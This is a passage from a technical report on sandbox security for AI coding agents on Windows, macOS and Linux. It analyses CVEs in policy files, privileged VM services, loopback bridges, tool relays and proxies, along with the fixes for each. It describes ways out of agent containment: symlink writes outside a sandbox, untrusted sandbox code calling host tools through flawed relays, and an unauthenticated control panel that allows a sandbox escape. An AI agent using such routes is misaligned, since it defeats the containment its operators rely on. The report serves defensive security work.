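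Setup can also fail because a company forbids part of it. OpenAI's list of common causes includes rules against creating local accounts, changing the firewall or giving the sandbox accounts the log-on rights they need. Codex may then switch to the fallback sandbox, which still limits file writes but has only the prototype's weak network controls. A company may have good reasons to forbid new accounts, but applying that rule here will leave its agents less well contained.

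Windows support may eventually make these additions unnecessary. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June. A developer specifies what an agent may do, and Windows enforces those limits. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that collects one OpenAI engineer's code changes, lists a September change that lets Codex users choose MXC and skip the older setup prompts. The engineer already calls the elevated and unelevated sandboxes "legacy" in the notes. If MXC replaces them, new installations may not need the accounts, the passwords or the runner, but machines that already have them will keep them until someone removes them.

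### Policy files for the whole machine

Companies often want to decide what agents may do on their computers. Coding tools support this with policy files that apply to every user of a machine. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes the version for Claude Code. An administrator can use it to stop the agent from reading certain files, turn off the mode that skips permission checks, or restrict the websites that sandboxed commands can reach. A developer's own settings can't override these, except in a few cases where the developer's value is stricter.

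OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar file for Codex, which an administrator can use to rule out full-access mode or require approval before certain commands. If a developer chooses a forbidden value, Codex switches to an allowed one and notifies the developer.

A policy file can also start programs. Both products let administrators use it to define hooks, which can, for example, check each command before the agent runs it. A hook runs with the rights of whoever is using the tool, so anyone who can write to the policy file can run programs as every person who uses the tool on that machine, including its administrators.

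### CVE-2026-35603

Before version 2.1.75, Claude Code on Windows looked for its policy file in a folder under ProgramData, where ordinary users can create folders by default. Claude Code's folder did not exist until someone made it, and the program did not check who owned it or could write to it. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), a local user with few rights could create the folder and supply a policy that Claude Code would load for everyone on the machine.

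The flaw mattered only on a computer with more than one user, and the victim had to start Claude Code after the attacker had placed the file. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), the Cymulate researchers who also found the flaw in Codex's channel, explain in *CVE-2026-35603* that the attacker's commands would run with the victim's rights, outside any sandbox, and could read the victim's source code and login keys. If the victim was an administrator, the attacker could take over the machine. The file would also stay in place and affect every later session.

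The machines at risk were mainly those whose administrators had never used the feature for restricting agents, and the people exposed may not have known it existed. Where a company had already installed a policy file, the file normally belonged to an administrator and ordinary users could not replace it. On other machines, any user could create one.

OSV's *Claude Code* (2026) gives the flaw two severity scores, 7.3 (high) under CVSS version 3.1 and 5.4 (medium) under version 4.0. Both scores assume a local attacker with few rights who could do serious damage. For version 4.0, the assessors also recorded that the victim only has to use the program as usual. That version has a separate factor for whether an attack depends on conditions on the target machine, and the assessors recorded that this one does. Version 3.1 has no such factor, and the assessors rated the attack's complexity as low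 under it. The separate factor may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions also calculate their scores differently.

The score of 7.3 is the better guide for a server on which several developers use Claude Code every day, because the special conditions are already met. On a laptop with a single account, the flaw gives an attacker almost nothing. Tenable's *CVE-2026-35603* (2026) lists an estimated probability of exploitation of 0.012%, and MITRE's entry includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no known exploitation. Both describe the flaw in general, so they offer little reassurance to an administrator of shared machines.

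The researchers reported the flaw on January 5, 2026. The fix moved the policy file to Program Files, where only administrators can normally write, and Anthropic ended support for the old location in version 2.1.75. Anthropic emailed affected customers beforehand because the move would disrupt companies that had already installed a policy. The warning was important because Claude Code treats a missing policy file as normal and runs without it, so a company that updated the program but left its file in the old folder could have lost its restrictions without seeing an error.

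Claude Code on Windows now looks for a policy in four places, in the order shown here. By default, it uses the first policy it finds and ignores most of the contents of any others.

| Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's servers or a company gateway | The organization's administrators |
| Registry (Windows's settings database), part for the whole machine | Administrators of the machine |
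| File in Program Files | Administrators of the machine |
| Registry, part for one user | That user |

A policy in the user's part of the registry affects only the user who wrote it, so it is no threat to other people. It has the lowest priority so that a developer can't use it to override the company's policy. A developer with administrator rights can edit both the file and the registry, so neither is a defence against that developer. Anthropic suggests that companies use device-management software to restore the policy at regular intervals.

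### Where a policy file belongs

A policy file that applies to every user must be in a place where only administrators can write. If the software keeps it in a shared location such as ProgramData, the installer must create the folder and lock it before anyone runs the program. Otherwise, a user could create the folder first, and would then normally own it and be able to change its permissions. If the folder already exists, the installer should check who owns it, replace the owner and permissions if necessary, and treat any files inside as untrusted.

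A tool installed without administrator rights can't lock a folder against its own user. It therefore has to look for instructions that apply to everyone in a place where ordinary users can't create anything, such as Program Files. Otherwise, if the folder is missing, an ordinary user could create it. Avoiding an administrator prompt, a goal that shaped the first Codex sandbox, thus limits where a tool can safely look for these instructions.

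Kalendarov and colleagues found that Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, like Claude Code, loaded machine-wide settings from unprotected folders. When they published in June 2026, Cursor had given no formal answer, OpenAI had not committed to a fix, and Google had said it would change its documentation. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* tells administrators to protect the policy file with suitable permissions. This advice helps only on machines with an administrator who reads it. Until a tool's maker changes the location, a company can create and lock the folders itself, even if it has no policy to put in them.

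Only administrators should be able to change the policy file, but every user's copy of Claude Code must be able to read it. If the operating system blocks Claude Code from reading the file and no other administrator policy applies, the session starts without the restrictions. If the file is readable but malformed, Claude Code does not start. That rule is sensible for a protected file, but in a folder that everyone can write to, any user could corrupt the file and stop all the others from working.

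Policies delivered over the internet don't depend on who can write to a local folder, but they may fail to arrive. Codex keeps a signed copy of the last policy it received. OpenAI says that if Codex has no valid copy and can't fetch a new one, it continues without that policy. A company that depends on the restrictions may want a protected local file as well.

The same protection has to cover everything a policy file refers to. Claude Code accepts a policy file that is a link to another file, even one outside the protected folder, though it shows a warning. If ordinary users can edit that other file, they control the policy. A policy can also name a helper program that calculates the settings, or the program that builds the Linux sandbox. Codex enforces the hooks in its policy, but the company has to deliver the scripts they run. If an administrator locks the policy file but keeps those scripts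 in a folder the whole team can edit, anyone on the team can change what the hooks do.

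## Background services with system privileges

Codex's setup program has administrator rights only while it runs. Running a virtual machine requires these rights more often, because a program has to create, start and stop it whenever the agent works. On Windows, this program is often a background service that keeps its high privileges for as long as it runs.

### Why a virtual machine needs a helper

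Claude Cowork is the part of Claude Desktop that does general office work with a user's files. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company gave Cowork a stronger boundary than Claude Code because a developer can usually judge a shell command before approving it, but many office workers can't. Cowork's boundary therefore can't depend on the user's approval.

Anthropic therefore put a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. It has its own kernel, files and processes, and it can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder on the user's disk. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, but whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program to the host, so that only shell commands and the code Claude writes run in the virtual machine.

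The hypervisor, a part of the operating system, keeps the virtual machine separate from the rest of the computer. On Windows, Cowork uses the Host Compute System, which Microsoft describes as an interface for starting and controlling virtual machines and containers. A helper may also have to do other tasks. Docker Desktop ran containers in a virtual machine on developers' computers years before Cowork existed. According to Docker, its Windows service not only creates, starts and stops the virtual machine but also moves the machine's disk file, checks that the necessary Windows features are on, and adds entries to the file in which Windows looks up computer names.

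An ordinary user can't do all of this, so Docker and Anthropic have an administrator approve one installation, after which a service does the privileged work. Running the whole application as administrator would be too risky, as it would be for Codex, and asking for approval every time would annoy people and shut out employees without an administrator password. When Docker Desktop uses Hyper-V, Windows's own hypervisor, its service starts with the computer and runs even while the application is closed, so that people can open the application without administrator rights. An administrator must also install Cowork's service. According to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude Desktop for Windows*, people without those rights can install Claude but can't use Cowork on the desktop.

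Like any program, a service runs under an account. The most powerful choice is LocalSystem, usually called SYSTEM. Its token includes the security identifiers of SYSTEM and the Administrators group, which have access to most objects on the computer, according to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*. The account has no password, so developers don't have to store one, whereas OpenAI stores passwords for the Codex sandbox accounts. Microsoft nevertheless tells developers to give a service only the permissions it needs, and to avoid LocalSystem unless the service has a reason to use it, such as needing administrative privileges. Microsoft's *Using the LocalSystem Account as a Service Logon Account* warns that a bug in a LocalSystem service can damage the whole system, so the service's documentation should justify the choice to administrators.

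### CVE-2026-44470

Cowork's service, CoworkVMService, ran as SYSTEM and created files in the folder that holds the virtual machine. A local user without administrator rights could write to this folder and replace it. According to MITRE, the service didn't check whether the folder was a junction, a Windows link to another folder. The user could therefore make the service create a SYSTEM-owned file in a location of their choice and use this to gain higher privileges. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Desktop 1.3834.0.

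Anthropic tells administrators that Cowork keeps its workspace in the user's application data folder. Cowork probably uses this location because a program with only the user's rights can save a new virtual machine there without asking for approval. The location was harmless as long as every program that worked there had only the user's rights.

GitHub, which published the advisory, scored the flaw 8.5 out of 10 (high) under CVSS version 4.0. NIST, the US standards agency, had not added its own score, according to its *CVE-2026-44470 Detail*. The policy-file flaw in Claude Code scored 5.4 under the same version. The difference is reasonable, because GitHub assessed that exploiting CVE-2026-44470 requires no special conditions and no action by anyone other than the attacker.

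The flaw could be exploited by a second user of the computer or by malware running as its only user. With higher privileges, that malware might switch off security software or survive a cleanup of the user's account. CVE-2026-44470 therefore mattered even on a personal laptop, unlike the policy-file flaw. CISA found no known exploitation, but it made that assessment within hours of the CVE record's publication on May 13, 2026, so the finding is little evidence of what happened in the following months.

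MITRE's record lists the affected product as "claude-code", but the flaw is in Claude Desktop. The command-line tool called "claude-code" has version numbers beginning with 2.1, so an automated scanner that compares names and versions could miss a vulnerable copy of Claude Desktop.

Like Hardy's compiler, CoworkVMService used its own authority in a place a user had chosen. Checking the folder first helps, but not if the user can still replace the folder after the check. A privileged program is safer if it works only in folders that less privileged users cannot change.

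Links also cause problems at lower levels of privilege. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox that let a contained process create symbolic links, the more general kind of file-system link. Claude Code could then write outside the project. This was an escape, but the damage should be limited to what Claude Code's user could change. Anthropic's engineers warn of a similar mistake with the folders that Cowork shares with its virtual machine. The software has to check where a link leads before allowing access.

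The same engineers conclude that the standard parts of their products, such as the hypervisor, have been dependable, while the parts Anthropic wrote have failed. CoworkVMService fits this pattern. The advisory describes a weakness in the program Anthropic added to manage the Windows hypervisor, but none in the hypervisor itself.

### Older software with the same structure

Antivirus programs have combined high privileges with untrusted input for decades. The scanner usually runs as SYSTEM because it has to read every user's files and remove malware. It also opens files that an attacker may have designed to exploit it, and deletes or moves files in folders that ordinary users control. A bug in how it does either can give a local user or the author of a malicious file far more access than a bug in an ordinary program would.

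On Linux, some sandbox launchers are setuid programs, which run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. The owner is usually root, the administrator account. The launcher needs these rights only briefly, to build the restricted environment, but any user who is allowed to run it can choose its options. Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines, comes with a launcher called the jailer, which root starts instead of an ordinary user. The jailer prepares a restricted folder, then gives up root's rights before Firecracker runs. This leaves no privileged process waiting for requests from ordinary users, though the jailer still has to handle files safely while it has root's rights.

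To use the features of Docker's service that need higher privileges, a user must belong to a group called docker-users. According to Docker's documentation, if the installation includes Windows containers, which run directly on the host, every member of that group can become an administrator of the computer. This follows from the design, so no patch will remove it. Companies that don't use Windows containers should probably choose the installer option that leaves them out.

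### The dispute over local attackers

On March 20, 2026, Armadin, which develops software for simulating attacks, reported a different problem with CoworkVMService. Its researchers had found that malware already on a Windows computer could run its own code in Cowork's virtual machine, with full control there and without the usual network limits. Anthropic replied four days later that this was not a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Armadin published its findings on July 1. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin confirmed the problem on version 1.9255.2.0, which was released after the fix for CVE-2026-44470.

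There is a good case for Anthropic's position. Malware running as the user can already read that user's files, connect to the internet and start programs. Inside the virtual machine, it would find a Linux system containing little besides the user's shared folders, which it could already open from outside. Full control of that Linux system would not give it control of Windows. Malware can also bring its own emulator, a program that imitates a whole computer, and often run it without administrator rights. If software makers had to treat everything malware can do with a user's own programs as a flaw, almost every desktop application would have one.

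Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Armadin argues that virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, and that putting them on the computers of non-technical staff creates places that EDR software struggles to monitor. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* also tells administrators that EDR tools can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers recall that corporate security teams asked about this while evaluating Cowork. Armadin adds that an intruder, not just the agent, could use this blind spot.

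As a partial substitute, Anthropic lets companies collect records of what the agent did, though its engineers concede that this is not live monitoring. According to Anthropic, Cowork activity did not yet appear in audit logs in June 2026. The company has since added this activity to the interface administrators use for compliance records. But these records cover Claude's work, so code that an intruder ran in the virtual machine without going through Claude would probably not appear in them.

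The reason SiliconANGLE attributes to Anthropic is too broad to be a general rule. An attacker must also be able to run code on the computer to exploit CVE-2026-44470 or the policy-file flaw, yet Anthropic fixed both. A more useful test is whether the attacker gains access he didn't already have.

AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an advisory from a group of security researchers that issues its own CVE numbers, reports that Cowork on macOS verified the virtual machine's disk image when downloading it but not each time it started. Malware running as the user could alter the stored image, and the changes would remain until an update replaced it. AHA! says it told Anthropic on May 3 and got no response. Rapid7, a security company, advises upgrading beyond version 1.2278.0, the last version AHA! confirmed as affected, but AHA! names no version with a fix.

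| Case | Attacker starts with | Attacker could gain | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44470 | an ordinary account on the computer | higher privileges on Windows | fixed |
| Policy-file flaw (CVE-2026-35603) | an ordinary account on a shared computer | the rights of anyone who starts Claude Code | fixed |
| Armadin's report | code running on the computer | a place to run code that EDR can't inspect | not a security issue |
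| CVE-2026-7574 | code running as the user | lasting control of the virtual machine, and secrets used in its sessions | none, according to AHA! |

In the first two cases the attacker gains rights that belong to someone else, and hardly anyone would dispute that these are security flaws. AHA! scored its own finding 8.7 under CVSS version 3.1, slightly more than GitHub gave CVE-2026-44470 under version 4.0, but the higher score doesn't mean the flaw is worse. AHA! treated the virtual machine as a separate system that the attack spreads into, which raises the score under version 3.1. Someone who regards the virtual machine as just another of the user's programs would score the flaw lower.

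Armadin's report describes a real but limited added exposure. The comparison of a machine before and after installation needs a row for the operation "run code where the company's security software can't see it". Installing Cowork may make this possible for malware on a company computer with EDR. The malware could hide in an emulator instead, but adding one might raise an alarm, while defenders expect Cowork's virtual machine to be present and busy. The company may still notice the traffic on its network. On a home computer without such monitoring, the attacker gains very little.

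Anthropic can therefore reasonably decline to call Armadin's finding a vulnerability, but a company deciding whether to install Cowork should still take it into account. Armadin recommends that companies that don't need Cowork uninstall Claude Desktop, which removes the service. For other companies, it suggests rules that restrict which programs may run. Anthropic's argument would fail if a defect let one user of a computer enter another user's session, because the intruder could then open files he couldn't open before.

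### Reducing what a service can do for an attacker

The surest remedy is to have no permanent service. Docker Desktop for Mac used to install a privileged helper the first time it ran. Docker says that since version 4.15 the helper no longer needs to run permanently, and the application instead asks for approval when a task requires it. On Windows, Docker now offers a single-user installation without the service. This version can't use Windows containers or Hyper-V, but it can still run Linux containers through WSL 2, a Windows feature that an administrator has to turn on once.

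Anthropic has moved in this direction for other reasons. Since October 2026, new Cowork sessions have run on its own servers by default. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explains that users disliked how the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and reduced performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. The agent's commands no longer need a virtual machine on the user's computer, but Anthropic now processes the files on its servers, which the customer's EDR software can't monitor either.

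Existing desktop deployments can still run sessions locally, and the version for US government agencies always runs Cowork's commands in the local virtual machine. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still explains how to restart CoworkVMService on Windows. Moving everyone to the cloud may not remove the service, so an administrator who does this should check whether it is still installed.

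If a service is necessary, it can run with fewer rights. Microsoft recommends using Network Service, a weaker built-in account, where possible, but a service that manages virtual machines may need more rights than that account has. In that case, the developer can run the service as LocalSystem and remove particular privileges, such as those for backing up any file or debugging other programs. The service's token would still identify it as SYSTEM, which can write to most protected folders, so removing privileges alone might not have stopped CVE-2026-44470.

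The service should also accept as few instructions as possible, because it has to check every option that a caller can set. Docker wrote the name of its virtual machine into the service's code, so a caller can't use the service to create or change any other. According to SiliconANGLE, CoworkVMService relied on the calling program to stay within its own session. The service should have enforced that limit itself, because an attacker who controls the calling program can ignore it.

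A service can also check who is calling it. Docker's service listens on a named pipe, a Windows channel between programs. Unlike a loopback port, a named pipe has an access control list, which Docker uses to allow connections only from members of the docker-users group. CoworkVMService checks that the calling program carries Anthropic's digital signature. A signature shows who made a program, but malware running under the same account may still be able to influence what the program does, so the service has to treat even a verified caller's requests as untrusted.

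A privileged service should keep the files it uses in a protected folder. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, from an older guide to Hyper-V, recommends giving only administrators and SYSTEM full control over a folder for virtual disks, while other users control only what they create inside it. If files must stay in a user's own folder, a Windows service can temporarily take on that user's rights, so that Windows refuses anything the user couldn't do directly. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the service no longer applies its own authority to a location someone else chose.

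AHA! likewise recommends storing Cowork's disk image where ordinary users can't change it, and verifying the image before every start. But Claude Desktop couldn't replace an image in a protected location with only the user's rights, so a privileged program would have to install each update and verify that it came from Anthropic. That would add more code in which a mistake could affect the whole computer.

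## Local ports, sockets and relays between sandbox and host

A contained agent has to exchange information with programs outside its sandbox. It may need a browser or a tool that runs on the host, and its user needs a way to watch and direct it. Whoever builds the sandbox therefore adds channels, and the program that receives requests on each channel needs a rule for whose requests to accept.

### What passes through the channels

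Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, can run a coding agent such as Codex inside a sandbox while the developer's application runs outside it on the host. According to Vercel's *Tools*, the agent edits files and runs shell commands in the sandbox, but the developer can also give it tools that run in the application. For example, if the agent needs to look up a customer's account, the application can use its own database password and return only the result, so the password never enters the sandbox.

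For Codex, the SDK puts a small program called a bridge inside the sandbox. The application connects to it through a port, a numbered entry point for network connections. According to Vercel's *HarnessAgent*, some other agents, such as Pi, run on the host and don't need this port. Running on the host removes one channel, but it also puts the agent's main program outside the sandbox.

Programs on the same machine commonly connect to each other through a loopback port or a Unix socket. Unlike a loopback port, a Unix socket appears in the file system and has an owner and permissions, as a file does.

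### Why a local connection doesn't identify the caller

A service that listens only on loopback can't be reached directly from other computers, but this doesn't limit who can connect from the same computer. Another user's program, or a service account with very few rights, can usually connect as easily as the developer can. *Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao et al., 2018) studied poorly secured communication between programs on one computer, and counted shared home computers and machines with guest accounts among those at risk.

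The user's web browser is also a local program, and it runs code from every site the user visits. Before version 1.0.216, the coding agent OpenCode started a local server that didn't authenticate its callers. GitHub's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) warns that any local process, and any website, could use this server to run commands with the user's privileges. The server ran whether or not the agent was contained, so containment did not add this exposure. But a sandbox maker who opens a similar port has to expect requests from local processes and websites too.

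### CVE-2026-28468

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant whose central program, the Gateway, runs on the host. Users can run the agent's tools in Docker containers and give the agent a browser in a separate container. When the sandboxed browser was on, OpenClaw started a bridge on loopback that accepted commands for the browser.

The bridge didn't require a password or token. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22494 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces OpenClaw's advisory, which warns that any process on the machine could control the browser, read its pages and take session data from websites it was logged in to. The flaw was in the first release with the bridge, 2026.1.29-beta.1, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.2.14 after Adnan Jakati of the security company Praetorian reported it.

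OpenClaw already required authentication from other local programs that controlled a browser, and only the code that set up the sandboxed browser left it out. On a shared computer, people who chose the sandboxed browser were therefore more exposed to colleagues than people who didn't. For those who couldn't update, the advisory recommended turning the sandboxed browser off.

The damage depended on which sites the browser was logged in to. An intruder would have found little of value if the agent used the browser only to read public documentation, but a great deal if it was logged in to a company's email. Malware running as the user would probably have gained less than another user on the machine would, because someone who can run Docker containers can usually already look inside them.

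OpenClaw's advisory scored the flaw 7.1 under CVSS version 3.1, while Praetorian's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists 7.7. The difference comes from how many rights an attacker needs beforehand. OpenClaw assumed a few, but VulnCheck, the security company that submitted the record, revised its assessment to none on March 6, according to the change history at NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database. The higher score fits OpenClaw's description better, since the bridge accepted any process. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-28468* gives a score of 8.5 under version 4.0.

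Since the fix, the bridge always authenticates its callers and can listen only on loopback. OpenClaw also added tests for this, because nobody using the browser would notice a missing check.

### Three more flaws in the same browser

OpenClaw also lets the user watch the sandboxed browser through a viewing channel. OSV's *GHSA-25gx-x37c-7pph* (2026) records that this channel had no password either, although by default only programs on the same machine could reach it. Version 2026.2.21 added a separate password for each container and short-lived links for viewers. Existing containers kept the old behaviour after the update until the user rebuilt them.

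The page that helps viewers connect then turned out to be reachable without the bridge's authentication. According to OSV's *GHSA-92jp-89mq-4374* (2026), this problem began in release 2026.2.21, which had fixed a missing check on the viewing channel, so that fix probably introduced it.

The most far-reaching of these flaws was in a relay for the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which developers use to inspect and control a browser. NVD's *CVE-2026-43581 Detail* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.4.10, the relay listened on all network interfaces instead of only loopback. OpenClaw's February fix had restricted the bridge to loopback, but evidently nobody had applied the same rule to the relay.

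The published scores are based on an attacker on an adjacent network, which could be another laptop on the same Wi-Fi or another container on the same internal Docker network, depending on how the owner had set up the machine. Such an attacker would gain a lot from access to a logged-in browser. According to OpenClaw's documentation, browser containers have a separate Docker network by default, which should keep unrelated containers away. Since the fix, the relay also restricts by default which addresses can connect.

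OpenClaw and VulnCheck again disagreed about severity. OpenClaw scored the flaw 7.5, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35595 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), assuming that the attacker has some privileges and that the damage stays within the affected system. VulnCheck scored it 9.0, assuming that the attacker needs no privileges and can also seriously damage other systems. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38236 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) lists a score of 9.6 under the older CVSS 3.1.

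| Part of the sandboxed browser | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control bridge (CVE-2026-28468) | from 2026.1.29-beta.1 | 2026.2.14 | 7.1 or 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Viewing channel | up to 2026.2.19-2 | 2026.2.21 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Viewer's helper page | from 2026.2.21 | 2026.4.10 | – | 6.9 |
| DevTools relay (CVE-2026-43581) | before 2026.4.10 | 2026.4.10 | 9.6 | 7.5 or 9.0 |

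All four flaws are in channels that let someone outside the container use or watch the browser inside it, not in Docker's isolation. Anyone reviewing such a feature should list every channel and check each one separately, because a password on the control bridge doesn't protect the viewing channel.

### Relays that run tools on the host

In the AI SDK, a relay passes the agent's requests for host tools to the application. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, two advisories published on July 20, 2026, describe the same mistake in the relays for Codex and OpenCode, respectively. Each relay tried to identify the agent's own helper program by a sign that other callers could also show.

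As a result, untrusted code in the sandbox, such as code from a malicious package the agent had installed for a project, could use any tool the application offered, even though the model had not called it. These tools might look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. An attacker could exploit the flaw only on Linux, during an active session, and if the developer had provided at least one host tool.

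GitHub scored both flaws 6.3 (medium) under CVSS version 4.0, based on serious damage to systems beyond the sandbox but little to the sandbox itself. How concerning the flaws are depends on what the tools can do. Anyone could use a weather lookup without causing harm, but a tool that deploys software to customers deserves far more attention than a medium score suggests.

The flaw may not have added any risk compared with running the agent uncontained. Without a sandbox, the malicious package would have run on the host and could probably have read the application's secrets directly. But the flaw removed part of the sandbox's benefit, because the developer had kept the tools outside it to control how sandboxed code could use them.

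The fixed relays no longer try to recognize the calling program. When the model requests a tool, the bridge records a short-lived authorization that works once, for that tool and that exact input. Like Hardy's capability, it permits one particular action. It doesn't prevent hidden instructions from causing the model to request the wrong tool, but Vercel also lets developers require a person's approval for individual host tools.

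The official records contain errors that could lead someone to install the wrong update. The description of CVE-2026-64650 names the OpenCode package, but Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) shows that the record's product field names the Codex package. The description of CVE-2026-64651 gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version, but Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) shows that the version field lists all versions before 1.0.29 as affected. Updating both packages to at least 1.0.29 makes it unnecessary to resolve these discrepancies.

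### A control panel open to outsiders

DeepSeek Harness, an open-source coding tool that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in August 2026, has a browser-based control panel that sends commands to a server on loopback. According to VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass*, this server required no credentials and granted access based on information that the caller supplied, without checking where the connection came from.

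By default, other machines couldn't reach the port. But people who work on a remote computer often forward a local port to their laptop or publish it through a tunnel or web server. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* reports that outsiders who could reach the port could take full control of the agent and download every stored conversation. The same flaw allowed an escape from the sandbox. OX Security reported it on August 24, and DeepSeek fixed it three days later in version 0.1.2-alpha.1.

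Checking the connection's address would not have been enough to block these outsiders. A forwarding program on the same machine opens its own connection to the server, so a visitor from the internet appears to be a local caller. The server's existing check stopped hostile websites from using the panel through the user's browser, but it failed against callers that weren't browsers.

VulnCheck's 9.4 score is based on the assumption that the attacker can reach the server over a network. That is realistic for a remote development machine with a published port. On a laptop whose owner has never forwarded the port, the only outsiders that can reach the server are other users and programs on the laptop.

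The control panel comes with the harness, so an uncontained copy of the agent would have had the same exposure. But the panel can also raise the agent's permissions, so a company that relies on the sandbox has to protect the panel as carefully as the sandbox and include it in any review of who can change the agent's limits.

### The Docker socket

Docker's background program usually runs as root and receives commands through a Unix socket. It can give a new container access to any folder on the host, so permission to use the socket amounts to administrator rights. Anthropic warns that allowing access to this socket from Claude Code's sandbox "effectively grants access to the host system".

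Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers may be tempted to allow access to the Docker socket. Anthropic's alternative is to let specific Docker commands run outside the sandbox, under the usual approval rules. These commands have the developer's full access, so the list of them should be short. On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter, so an auditor should check for it.

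OpenClaw's default sandbox needs the socket because the Gateway uses it to create containers. People who run the Gateway itself in a container therefore have to pass the host's socket into that container to use the sandbox. An attacker who takes over the Gateway can then control the host, whereas without the sandbox, the container could have limited the damage. OpenClaw's documentation tells users never to pass the socket to the agent's own containers, and the software refuses to mount it there.

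On a Linux workstation, the usual way to let a developer run Docker containers is to add their account to the docker group, whose members can write to Docker's socket. If someone does this only to install an agent's sandbox, malware running as the developer gains a new way to get administrator rights. Docker's rootless mode avoids this by running the background program under an ordinary account instead of as root.

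### Local binding on macOS

Developers often want an agent to start a test server or connect to a local database. By default, Claude Code's sandbox on macOS prevents both. The allowLocalBinding setting permits them, but it also lets sandboxed commands connect to every other service on the machine's loopback address. Anthropic warns that a service without authentication, such as a debugger, can then act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf, making it a confused deputy.

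The allowLocalBinding setting also lets other machines connect to a sandboxed command if the command listens on an address other than loopback. A test server with a customer database behind it might then be open to everyone on an office network. An agent without a sandbox could have started the same server, so the setting removes some of the sandbox's protection but doesn't make the machine less secure than it would be with no sandbox.

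On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private loopback address, and the setting has no effect. Neither a colleague nor the developer's own browser can reach a test server running there. To use a database on the host directly, the developer has to run the command outside the sandbox, without file or network limits. Neither system has a setting that opens only one local port to direct connections, so on both, a developer who needs a single port may end up allowing much broader access.

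### Ways to identify a caller

The receiving program can require a secret that it gave only to the intended caller. In the AI SDK, the application and the bridge share a random 32-byte token, according to Vercel's *Codex* and *OpenCode*. Such a token has 2^256 possible values, far too many to guess. Developers can supply their own function that takes the sandbox's ID and creates a token, but Vercel requires the token to be secret. A token calculated from the ID alone would give no protection against someone who knew the ID.

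Programs also have to avoid exposing a secret when they pass it to each other. OpenClaw puts the password for its viewing channel in a part of the link that browsers don't send to servers, which keeps it out of server logs. Because a secret works over a network, it can protect a control panel even after someone forwards the port.

The operating system can check whether a process is allowed to connect to a Unix socket. According to the Linux manual (Arch Linux's copy), connecting requires write permission on the socket, and the permissions of its folder also apply. The standard that Linux and macOS both broadly follow doesn't require systems to check permissions on the socket itself, so it is safer to put the socket in a private folder as well.

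The receiving program can also check which user is at the other end. Apple's *bsd/man/man4/unix.4* describes how a server on macOS can obtain its caller's user ID and groups, and Linux has a similar feature. The operating system supplies this information, so the caller can't simply make it up. But bubblewrap normally runs the agent's commands under the developer's account, so this check can't distinguish the agent from the developer, or the agent's helper from a malicious package in the same sandbox.

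The table shows which callers each method stops if the developer implements it correctly. The last column covers a relay whose intended caller is also in the sandbox, as in the AI SDK.

| Method | Host on the network | Second user | Website in the user's browser | Malware running as the user | Other code in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on loopback | yes, unless someone forwards the port | no | no | no | no |
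| Secret for each session | yes | yes | yes | no | only if it can't read the secret |
| Permissions on a Unix socket | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| System check of the caller's user | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| One-time authorization for each request | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

No method in the table reliably stops malware that runs as the user outside the sandbox, because such malware can usually read the user's secrets or interfere with the user's programs. This weakness matters most when the channel leads to a service with system privileges, as Cowork's does.

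Callers also need to identify the receiving program, or they may send secrets and commands to an impostor. OpenAI's fix for the Codex channel on Windows included such a check. On Linux, a caller can look up which user the server belongs to, but the result is recorded when the server starts listening, as Tikhonov (2023) explained in a correction to the manual. A server that starts listening as root and then drops root privileges still appears to be root.

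## Proxies, package caches and gateways

An agent with no internet access can't install packages or read online documentation. Sandbox makers therefore usually block direct connections and route the agent's traffic through a proxy on the user's machine. The proxy can connect to hosts that the agent can't, and some proxies also read the traffic or hold the user's credentials.

### Checking hostnames

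Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct route to the network. On Linux, they run in a network namespace, an isolated view of the network with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the system's sandbox by default blocks every connection except to Claude Code's proxy. Anthropic explains that environment variables direct tools such as npm and Git to this proxy. Programs that ignore the variables, including most database drivers, can't connect. The Codex prototype for Windows also relied on settings that tools read, but it left the direct route open.

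Suppose the agent installs a package from the npm registry:

1. The npm program asks the proxy for a connection to registry.npmjs.org.
2. The proxy compares this name with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its address and connects.
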